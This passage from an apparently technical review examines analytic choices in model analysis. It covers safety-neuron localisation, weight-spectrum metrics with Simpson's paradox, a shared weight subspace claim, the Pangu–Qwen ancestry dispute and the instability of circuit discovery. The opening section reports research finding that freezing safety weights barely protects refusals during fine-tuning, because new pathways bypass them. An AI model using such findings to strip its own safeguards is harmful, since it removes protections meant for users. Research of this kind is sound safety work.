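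Localisation may also depend on the kind of input. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) studied ten models that accept both text and images. It found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model for harmful text, mostly in the MLPs of the middle layers, but no more than nine for harmful images, in no consistent place. However, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that 70% to 80% of safety neurons overlap between text and images in the same language. Differences in models, data or selection methods could each explain the conflict. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautiously concludes that some refusal behaviour is modular but safety as a whole is not.

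A safety region could also consist of particular directions in a weight matrix, rather than a list of weights or neurons. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared the weight changes produced by safety training, by training on harmful answers and by training on maths. Safety training increases refusals and harmful training reduces them, so these two weight changes should have the most in common if safety has its own subspace. However, they were never the most similar of the three pairs, and were sometimes the least similar. When the team filtered safety-related directions out of an update from training on both maths and harmful examples, harmfulness and maths performance fell together.

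### Whether freezing the region would help

Protecting safety weights can require freezing only a small share of the model, even when the regions found with different datasets overlap little. In the SNIP example, freezing every weight that appeared in any of the ten regions would affect at most 2.8% of the weights, although an eleventh dataset would probably add more weights to freeze.

The larger doubt is whether freezing safety parameters preserves safety during fine-tuning. The papers that introduced SafeLayer and SafeNeuron reported that it did, but Wei and colleagues found that it gave little protection, even when they froze far more than 3% of the weights. They suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. If so, freezing the parameters behind a model's current refusals might not preserve those refusals, even if researchers found the same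 parameters with every dataset.

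## Weight statistics pooled over layers and claims about a model's ancestry

Some studies reduce each weight matrix to one or two numbers, such as the typical size of its entries, and average these numbers over layers or compare them between models. This takes little computation because it needs no data or gradients. But the results depend on which matrices researchers include and which models they group together. One such summary was the main evidence in a 2025 dispute over whether Huawei had built a language model from one of Alibaba's.

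### A trend that reverses when models are pooled

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, tried to predict the accuracy of image classifiers from their weights alone. For a weight matrix W with N rows, they computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which measure how strongly the matrix responds to inputs in different directions. In well-trained networks, large eigenvalues usually become rarer according to a power law,

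ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

where ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues near λ. If α is 2, doubling λ makes eigenvalues a quarter as common, and if α is 4, a sixteenth as common. A smaller α therefore means that a few directions are much stronger than the rest, which Martin and Mahoney interpret as a sign that the layer has learned correlations in the data. Their theory predicts values just above 2 in good models.

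They also used the spectral norm, which is the most a matrix can stretch any input. It measures the scale of the weights, whereas α measures the shape of the spectrum and stays the same if every weight doubles. Standard learning theory gives stronger guarantees for models with small norms, so a lower spectral norm should be better, as should a lower α.

A model's score is the average of its layers' values, or of their logarithms for the norm. When averaging α, Martin and Mahoney left out layers with a value of 8 or more, because such values suggest that the power law fits badly or that the matrix still looks random. If a model has four layers with values of 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 9, its average is 4.5 with the last layer and 3.0 without it. One unusual layer can distort the average, as with influence scores, but dropping it also hides a layer that may have learned very little.

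The contest had supplied about 150 classifiers in two collections. The second collection had 54 networks in four groups, with 7, 10, 10 and 13 layers. Networks in the same group differed only in training settings, such as batch size and dropout. In all four groups, α tended to fall as test accuracy rose, with rank correlations from −0.25 to −0.87. But when Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, α rose with accuracy. The spectral norm rose with accuracy within each group, though hardly at all in one, but fell with accuracy when the groups were pooled. In the first collection, pooling reversed neither trend.

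Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Six invented models are enough to produce it:

| Model | Layers | Average α | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2.6 | 88% |
| B | 7 | 3.0 | 86% |
| C | 7 | 3.4 | 84% |
| D | 13 | 3.6 | 94% |
| E | 13 | 4.0 | 92% |
| F | 13 | 4.4 | 90% |

Among models of the same depth, accuracy falls by 5 points for each unit increase in α, but a straight line fitted to all six models rises by 2.7 points per unit. The line's slope has the same sign as a sum over the models, where each model contributes its α minus the mean α, times its accuracy minus the mean accuracy. Differences within each depth contribute −3.2 to this sum and the difference between the two depths contributes +9.0, so the total is +5.8.

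Someone choosing training settings for a 13-layer network should use the trend among networks of that depth, because the pooled trend depends on which depths the collection includes and how many models it has of each.

Martin and Mahoney's preferred measure, AlphaHat, multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue before averaging. This removed the reversal in the second collection. But in the first collection, AlphaHat had almost no relationship with accuracy in five of the six groups. In the sixth, it rose with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.70), although lower values should mean higher accuracy. So combining the two measures did not remove the need to analyze each group separately.

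### A shared subspace in selected layers

Researchers later used the exponent α to choose layers. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) claim that networks with the same architecture tend to use the same few directions in their weights, even when they learn different tasks. For each layer, they stack the weights of many models, subtract an average and find the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. They then rebuild a model from those directions alone and measure how much performance it loses. In the first three tests below, they rebuild models whose weights were not used to find the directions.

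| Models | Weights in the analysis | Original models | Rebuilt models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B | Query, key and value adapters | 73.7 (text overlap score) | 72.3 |
| About 500 vision transformers | All layers except the first and last | 91.3% accuracy | 87.8% |
| 9 ResNet-50 image classifiers | 52 convolution layers | 81.0% accuracy | 77.9% |
| 20 generators of 3D shapes | 18 of 22 layers | 0.051 (distance from true shape) | 0.087 |

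The ResNet figure is for directions that account for 80% of the variation. With 60%, accuracy fell to 56.7%, and with 95% it was 80.9%, almost the same as the original.

Kaushik and colleagues score each layer to judge whether the available models are good enough for this analysis:

q = (1 − e^(−N/20)) × F × e^(−σ)

N is the number of models and σ is the standard deviation of α across them. F is the average of e^(−(α−2)/2) over the models, counting any model whose α is outside 2 to 6 as zero. For 50 models with α close to 4 and σ of 0.5, the score is about 0.92 × 0.37 × 0.61, or 0.2, which is the usual minimum for keeping a layer. The layer's average α must also be between 2 and 6, σ must be at most 1, and at least half of the models must have α in that range.

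Kaushik and colleagues report the geometric mean of the scores both for all layers (individual weight matrices) and for only the layers they kept.

| Model family | Layers kept | Score, all layers | Score, kept layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 18 of 40 | 0.0518 | 0.3545 |
| GPT-2 | 23 of 49 | 0.0725 | 0.3059 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 116 of 224 | 0.0940 | 0.3290 |
| Flan-T5 | 179 of 216 | 0.0224 | 0.4850 |

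Flan-T5 has the lowest score when all layers are included and the highest after selection. A geometric mean is very sensitive to values near zero, and the two Flan-T5 scores imply that the 37 rejected matrices have a geometric mean of about 0.00000001. The ranking of model families therefore depends on whether the score includes a few very poor layers.

As Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge, the score does not measure whether the models share a subspace. This is an advantage because they are not selecting layers that already show the result they want. But the score favours layers with a low α, whose weights are already concentrated in a few strong directions. Such layers may be easier to compress, whether or not different models share those directions.

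The method leaves out the first and last layers because their shapes vary with the task. For language models, this should exclude the embedding table and the unembedding. The number of matrices scored is consistent with this for LLaMA-3-8B, where the 224 matrices match seven attention and MLP matrices in each of 32 layers, and for Flan-T5, where the 216 also match its attention and MLP matrices. For GPT-2 the number is 49, one more than the 48 in the smallest version's 12 layers, so that analysis may include an embedding table. Any claim of universality therefore applies mainly to the layers between the first and last.

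The reconstruction tests suggest that the result does not depend entirely on selecting layers by α. Kaushik and colleagues report no such selection for ResNet-50, and describe rebuilding all the weights between the first and last layers of the vision transformers, although only 18 of the 40 matrices met their criteria. The tests on 3D shape generators used selected layers, as did a test on StyleGAN2, which generates images. The usual criteria would have discarded most of StyleGAN2's layers, so the team relaxed them and kept 9 of 13. The rebuilt generators' images differed from the originals by a typical error of about 10% of the brightness range (about 20 decibels), even though the other four layers were unchanged.

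A more serious problem is that many of the models share an ancestor. The vision transformers are mostly public fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model, and the LLaMA and Flan-T5 collections are also fine-tuned models. Such models would share most of their structure even if training on new tasks had no tendency to converge. Subtracting the average does not remove this shared structure, because the method subtracts one average row from every row of the matrices rather than subtracting the pretrained weights.

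The ResNet-50 models avoid this problem because each started from its own random weights, but they are a weak test for another reason. The method treats each convolution kernel, a small grid of weights, as one vector. In the standard ResNet-50 design, 36 of the 52 layers have kernels with only one weight, so a single direction reproduces them perfectly. The other 16 layers have three-by-three kernels, so the shared subspace lies within nine dimensions. These kernels may be similar across networks only because neighbouring pixels in natural images are similar. A useful control would replace the shared directions with an equal number of fixed, smooth patterns.

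### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in 2025. That July, a group called the Honest AGI Community claimed that the model came from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, which has ordinary MLPs instead of experts. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei used upcycling, which means converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and continuing to train it.

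Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim in a public statement the same month. The lab said it had developed and trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips, had not built it by further training another company's model, and had designed original features into the architecture. It acknowledged that some of the code drew on open-source projects and said it had followed their licences. Reusing code does not copy trained weights, but it could lead to similar architectures and training settings.

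For each layer, Yoon and colleagues compute the standard deviation of all the weights in each of the query, key, value and output matrices, which gives four sequences of numbers per model. They correlate each sequence with the corresponding one from another model. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its sequence by interpolation.

| Matrix | Correlation between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5 14B |
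|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

In a comparison of 12 models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. Models within the Qwen family had correlations between 0.4 and 0.9, so the average for Pangu and Qwen was slightly higher than the top of that range. Yoon and colleagues also checked models of known ancestry. Three fine-tuned models had nearly the same patterns as the models they came from, and so did Qwen1.5-MoE, which its developers made by upcycling a smaller Qwen model.

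Huawei's documentation reports training on 13 trillion tokens. Much of this was continued training that did not erase the original pattern if Yoon and colleagues are right, whereas the model reached a similar pattern from its own starting point if Huawei is right. The correlations alone cannot show which happened, because they compare the sizes of the weights and not the weights themselves.

### What similar standard deviations can show

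Very different matrices can have the same standard deviation. For example, shuffling a matrix's entries destroys what it computes but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The evidence for copying must therefore come from the pattern across layers, and unrelated models might share that pattern if the weights in both tend to grow or shrink with depth.

Suppose the standard deviations in six successive layers, in thousandths, are 10, 12, 13, 15, 16 and 18 in one model and 10, 11, 13, 14, 16 and 17 in another. Their correlation is 0.98, but this comes entirely from the common upward trend. The changes from one layer to the next are 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 in the first model and 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 in the second, and their correlation is −1. Correlating the layer-to-layer changes in Pangu and Qwen would show whether they share the smaller irregularities as well as the trend. Shared irregularities would be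 harder to explain by similar training than a shared trend.

Yoon and colleagues rescale each sequence to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before correlating it. This makes the plots easier to compare but cannot change the correlations, which already ignore differences in mean and scale. Two models could have a correlation of 1 even if one had weights ten times as large. An analysis that took scale into account would need a different measure, such as the average percentage difference between the raw standard deviations.

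The choice of matrices also matters. Yoon and colleagues exclude normalisation weights and biases because these are easy to alter, and they note that MLP weights may be a poor choice because upcycling can modify them directly. Both reasons are defensible. Later in the paper, they do compare MLPs and find that the gate, up and down matrices of Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B also have very similar patterns. They present this comparison as plots, without correlation coefficients, and show one other pair for contrast, Qwen-2.5 14B and the larger Qwen2-57B-A14B, whose patterns differ substantially.

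The MLP comparison supports their claim because it finds the similarity in matrices outside the main analysis. But a difference in the MLPs would not have counted against the claim, since upcycling would have explained it. The embeddings raise the same difficulty. Pangu uses a different tokenizer from Qwen, and Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei randomly initialized the embeddings of tokens that did not match. A claim of copying is more convincing if the people making it say in advance which differences would count against it.

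Twelve models form only 66 pairs, which is too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the other 65 pairs were all unrelated and independent, and none had an average correlation as high as 0.927, almost 5% of unrelated pairs could still have one that high.

### Matching the matrices themselves

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, provide a better estimate of the error rate. On LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models, they set each method's threshold so that 1% of unrelated pairs would count as related. The standard-deviation method then detected 99.2% of the related pairs, compared with 37.4% for a method based on gradients and 63.4% for one based on internal activations. This is good evidence that the standard deviations carry information about ancestry.

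The benchmark is less informative about the Pangu case because it lacks some kinds of derived model, including pruned and upscaled ones. A 1% error rate also matters more when copying is rare. If one pair in 100 were related, a positive result at this threshold would be right only about half the time. A correlation far above the threshold would be stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how often unrelated models with similar designs have correlations that high.

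Zhang and Goldstein's own method, MDIR, compares the entries of matrices and starts with the embedding tables, which Yoon and colleagues did not use. It takes the rows for tokens that both vocabularies contain and finds the rotation that best turns one table into the other. If one model descends from the other, its dimensions should still mostly correspond to the original ones, so little rotation is needed. To allow for someone having shuffled the dimensions, the method also searches for the reordering that best matches the rotation. The strength of this match, c, can be at most n, the number of dimensions. For unrelated models, the rotation should be random, which gives

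p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! is the number of possible reorderings and corrects for having searched through all of them. In a model with 896 dimensions, the bound falls below 1 only when c exceeds about 102, and at c = 179.6 it is around 10^−4750.

That value comes from an experiment showing that a new tokenizer doesn't necessarily hide a model's ancestry, which is relevant because Pangu uses a different tokenizer. Zhang and Goldstein replaced Qwen2.5-0.5B's tokenizer, discarded its embeddings and trained new ones from scratch while continuing to train the rest of the model. The match was not significant after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but it was overwhelming after 3.3 billion, because the new embeddings had adapted to the layers inherited from the original model.

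In another experiment, they trained four small models using two random seeds and two datasets. MDIR matched models with the same seed and found no significant match between models with different seeds, even when trained on the same data. Yet some attention matrices in unrelated models had similar block patterns, which is a reason for caution about evidence of shared ancestry based on the standard deviations of attention weights.

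MDIR classified every pair in LeaFBench correctly. It gave a p-value of 10^−361,049 for Qwen1.5-MoE and the model it came from, the same known case of upcycling that Yoon and colleagues used. If the embeddings give no match, the method can test the query, key, value and MLP up matrices. It can also identify which layers correspond. It showed from the value matrices alone that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by the last 24, as its developers had reported.

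Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models and listed it as "of unclear origin". Their text gives no p-value or verdict for it, and they say they did not design MDIR to make direct accusations. A significant match with Qwen-2.5 14B would be much stronger evidence than the correlations, because it would contradict Huawei's account of independent training. But MDIR cannot show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

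## Circuit discovery run under thousands of defensible settings

Circuit discovery is the search for the connections inside a model that produce a particular behaviour, and the selected set is called a circuit. Analysts here choose which components count as part of the explanation, rather than which parameters to include in a calculation, as in the earlier cases. They make some of this choice openly, for example by leaving out the MLPs, but much of it follows from technical settings that affect which connections the method selects. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested 15,840 combinations of such settings on one model and one task. When two combinations both gave an answer, they disagreed 73% of the time about where in the model the behaviour happens or how many components it involves.

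### A circuit in GPT-2 small

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own query, key, value and output matrices. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP, or 156 components in total. Each component adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which all later components read. Circuit researchers therefore draw a connection, or edge, from every component to every later one.

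In layer b, counting from zero, each head can read from 1 + 13b sources, which are the embeddings and the 13 components of each earlier layer. It reads them separately for its queries, keys and values, so the layer's 12 heads have 36(1 + 13b) incoming edges. The MLP can also read from the 12 heads in its own layer, so it has 13 + 13b incoming edges. Across all layers, the heads have 31,320 incoming edges and the MLPs have 1,014. The final output has another 157, for a total of 32,491.

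Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the best-known circuit in this model by hand. In their task, indirect object identification, a typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the other 99.3% of the time.

The identified circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Switching off all the name movers reduced performance by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A circuit can therefore be missing components that the model would use if others failed.

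The 26 heads also cover only the attention part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs, normalisation weights and embeddings out of their interventions. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

### Scoring edges with gradients

To test one edge directly, a researcher runs the model on a normal prompt but replaces that edge's signal with its signal from a corrupted prompt, such as one with three unrelated names. The researcher then measures how much a metric L changes. For this task, L is often the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Each edge tested this way requires a separate run.

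Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the changes from two forward passes and one backward pass. If e is the signal on an edge, then

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Suppose the signal is a single number that falls from 2 to 0.5 under corruption, and the derivative of the logit difference with respect to the signal is 0.8. The estimated change is (0.5 − 2) × 0.8 = −1.2, so the edge seems to matter for choosing the right name. The method keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. These derivatives are with respect to signals, not weights as in earlier sections.

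The estimate assumes that L changes linearly between the two signals, but often it does not. In a small model that completes Python function documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the directly measured effects. A common variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

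Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much that figure depends on the ablation method.

The paper lists six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what to replace the original signal with, and whether to ablate at every position in the text. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination. For the indirect object circuit, ablating edges instead of components raised the score substantially. Replacing signals with those from one corrupted prompt gave lower scores than using an average over many, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating only at selected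 ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below zero.

Even the order of averaging can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives a score of 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a score for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the right answer should be clear. In one, an edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The edge counts as part of the circuit if its signal is set to zero, which destroys this information, but not if the signal is replaced with one from another input, which changes nothing. They conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation.

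Many of the settings therefore change the question, which makes them Type N decisions in Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms. For example, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for a circuit that includes what makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for one that only selects which name.

### Mahale's grid

Mahale took every option from a published implementation and ran them with the software library that Miller and colleagues had released.

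| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective, from which the method scores edges | 6 (a seventh failed to run) |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| How to corrupt the prompt | 4, for five of the ablation methods |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold the circuit has to meet | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the ablation methods do not use a corrupted prompt, so the ablation and corruption options form 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. The grid has 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each gave a circuit with 10 to 10,000 edges.

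A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file with a regulator. In the main version, the claim states which layers dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and how widely the circuit spreads over the model's components (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible claims.

### Flip rate and modal share

The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, give different claims. If N specifications gave a claim and n_c of them gave claim c, it is

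F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The modal share is the proportion that gave the most common claim:

π* = max_c n_c / N

For example, suppose five of ten specifications point to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers. The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 and N(N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 62/90, or 69%. The modal share is 50%. In a large grid with nine possible claims, the flip rate is highest, at about 89%, when all the claims are equally common.

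Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2% and a modal share of 41.1%. The claims break down as follows:

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The two most common claims contradict each other. One attributes the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the other to a few components, mainly in late layers.

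Mahale also measured how much the edges of each pair of circuits overlap, using the same ratio (IoU) as in the comparison of safety regions. The median overlap was 4%. Much of this low overlap is due to differences in circuit size. In 47% of the pairs, one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so the overlap could not exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

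### What standardising each choice removes

A regulator might hope to solve the problem by requiring everyone to use the same setting for one choice. Mahale estimated the effect of this requirement by comparing only specifications that share that setting.

| Choice standardised | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
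| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The metric matters most, but standardising it still leaves a flip rate of 59.4%. Standardising several choices together might help much more than these figures suggest. In Mahale's analysis, the interaction between ablation method and corruption accounts for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), and if only one of the two is fixed, circuit size can still vary with the other.

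Circuit size has a larger effect than any choice in the table. Comparing only circuits with the same number of edges reduces the flip rate to 27.5%. Also removing the size label from the claim, so that it names only the dominant layers, reduces the rate to 27.1%. Size is not one of the seven choices because it results from the other settings.

| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate | Flip rate of random circuits |
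|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The 27% flip rate at a fixed size includes the 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges, all of which lead to the same claim. Excluding them raises the rate to about 45%, and most of the remaining pairs compare two ten-edge circuits.

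Large circuits account for 87% of the specifications behind the most common claim, which is that the circuit is distributed and lies in the early layers. This follows from the counts, because no other distributed claim is common enough to cover the large circuits. But a circuit with 10,000 edges contains almost a third of the model's connections, and random circuits of that size touch all 156 components, so saying that it lies in the early layers conveys little. Much of the contradiction between early and late layers is therefore between very large circuits and very small ones.

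### A comparison that reverses

Mahale compared the results with random circuits of the same sizes. Pooled over all sizes, the random circuits seemed more stable than the discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%. At a fixed size, the discovered circuits were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3% for the random ones.

The pooled comparison misleads because random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every component, so they always lead to the same claim. Martin and Mahoney found the same kind of reversal when they pooled networks of different depths. The fixed-size comparison is fairer and shows that circuit discovery finds something about the model. Its result still depends on the mix of sizes, because discovered circuits are less stable than random ones between 500 and 2,000 edges.

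### Discarded specifications and uneven metrics

The 52.3% of specifications without a circuit were not spread evenly over the four metrics.

| Metric | Gave a circuit | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness usually measures how much a model's output worsens without the circuit, while sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. Comprehensiveness made up a quarter of the grid but accounts for 52% of the results. It also accounts for 77% of the pairs behind the 59.4% flip rate for a standardised metric, so that rate mainly describes comprehensiveness and might be quite different for another metric.

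These metrics also measure different things. Removing a few edges can break a behaviour that those edges can't produce on their own. The smallest circuits, with ten edges, were right on only about 51% of examples, close to the rate expected from guessing between two names. A competent analyst would probably not present one as a full account of how the model picks a name, yet they make up a third of the results. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues, for social science, that a multiverse should cover only assumptions someone is prepared to defend, and should report how much of the disagreement comes from those assumptions. Restricting Mahale's grid to circuits that perform the task well would make it a stronger test.

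The rule that turns circuits into claims is another possible weakness, since finer categories produce more flips. When Mahale varied the size boundaries, the flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%. A much vaguer claim, written for a person affected by a decision and with only two possible versions, still flipped on 39.5% of pairs. The size boundaries do not explain the instability, although every version of the claim groups together circuits of very different sizes.

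The study covers one small model from 2019 and one task. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M. The grid also leaves out some published methods, including ACDC, which tests edges directly and removes those with little effect.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Disagreement between circuits would matter less if they were alternative descriptions of the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give evidence that this happens. They used ACDC on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must supply the next word. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

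The average overlap between circuits ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.79 in the smallest. Circuits for rare and common words differed, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model has separate mechanisms for them. When edges found only for one frequency band were added to a core shared by all the circuits, the accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band. In the four larger models, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core alone lacked. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialisation".

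They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules used different components. The circuits for the two rules then differed in function as well as structure.

Mahale's reply uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often than chance two circuits are right or wrong on the same examples. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of examples. Kappa is 0 in that case and would be 1 if they always agreed. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but kappa was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

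This is not conclusive, because Makou and colleagues' circuits might also have a low kappa. In the four larger models, the circuits' average accuracies were between 88% and 96%. If their errors were unrelated, two circuits would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples, and the measured range was 78% to 93%. Two circuits can capture the same mechanism and still fail on different examples, since each fails where its own missing edges matter. The experiments that moved edges between circuits are stronger evidence for a shared mechanism. A similar test on Mahale's circuits would show whether edges selected under one specification also improve the circuits found under another.

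The choice of method may explain part of the difference between the studies. Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits of the same size as their ACDC circuits reached only 2% to 15% accuracy in the four larger models. Mahale's grid used methods from the EAP family, so some of the disagreement among its circuits may arise because they work poorly, rather than because the model has many valid explanations.

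Even if all the circuits shared a mechanism, the claims would still be a problem. If a company files a statement about early layers when another analyst would have written "late layers", the statement depends on its analyst's settings as much as on the model.

### Noise and non-unique explanations

This disagreement could arise because the data are too noisy to identify the best circuit, in which case better estimates would help. It may also arise because several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability, which no amount of data would resolve. Makou and colleagues describe earlier research that enumerated every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. It found many error-free circuits, several interpretations of each circuit, and more alternatives as the networks grew.

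Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much each edge's effect in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt. When they calculated the effects exactly, the standard deviation was about half the average effect size. The EAP approximation added more variation, and the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

They then drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and repeated the whole search. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In one comparison on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a circuit's overlap with the most typical one fell to 0.09. Another setting gave 0.07 on the indirect object task.

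Some of these circuits, like Mahale's ten-edge circuits, may be too poor to explain anything. The Llama circuits for the indirect object task had between 3 and 12 edges, and their outputs differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues say that instability on this scale is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its overlap averages above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

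Some circuits change little when the search is repeated. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated a search with three seeds and different subsets of the data, and found overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0, but it did not vary the search method. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC finds substantially different circuits when only the order in which it visits the heads in a layer changes, and that EAP finds different circuits when the names in the prompts change.

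Part of the variation may also reflect real differences in which circuits the model uses for different inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses a modified version of EAP to find circuits that are more stable under resampling and no less faithful. But it finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits, and recommends analysing each template separately. Averaging over templates could then produce a circuit that describes none of them well.

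Another response is to report the variation edge by edge. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs the search with many pruning thresholds and scores each edge by how often it is selected. *Certified Circuits* (2026) similarly runs the search on 1,000 altered versions of the data and leaves out neurons on which the runs are split. In image classifiers, the resulting circuits were smaller and more accurate than those from a simple majority vote.

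### A criterion for filing circuits as evidence

Mahale set out to test whether circuits could serve as evidence under the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers the system's general logic and the measures that help people interpret its outputs. It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role. The Act does not require circuits, but a provider might use one to support its documentation or explanation.

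Under the proposed criterion, a provider would first list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each. It would publish the program that turns circuits into claims, run the whole grid, and calculate the modal share. At a tolerance of α, the claim would be fit to file if

π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the specifications would have to support the same claim. Mahale's result of 41.1% fails at tolerances of 20%, 10% and 5%. The provider would also report the flip rate, the share of specifications discarded under each setting, and how pooled results change within groups, such as circuits of the same size.

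The criterion would spare a regulator from having to decide which settings are correct. But it measures agreement, and vague claims can produce high agreement. In Mahale's own data, a provider that defended only circuits with 5,000 or more edges would have a modal share of 100%, even though we would learn little about the model from its claim.

Providers would also have an incentive to list only settings that agree. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the settings itself, but it would then have to make two decisions that the criterion otherwise lets it avoid. It would have to decide whether a circuit should be sufficient for the behaviour or merely necessary, and which ablation defines the task.

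## What papers report about these choices and what they could report

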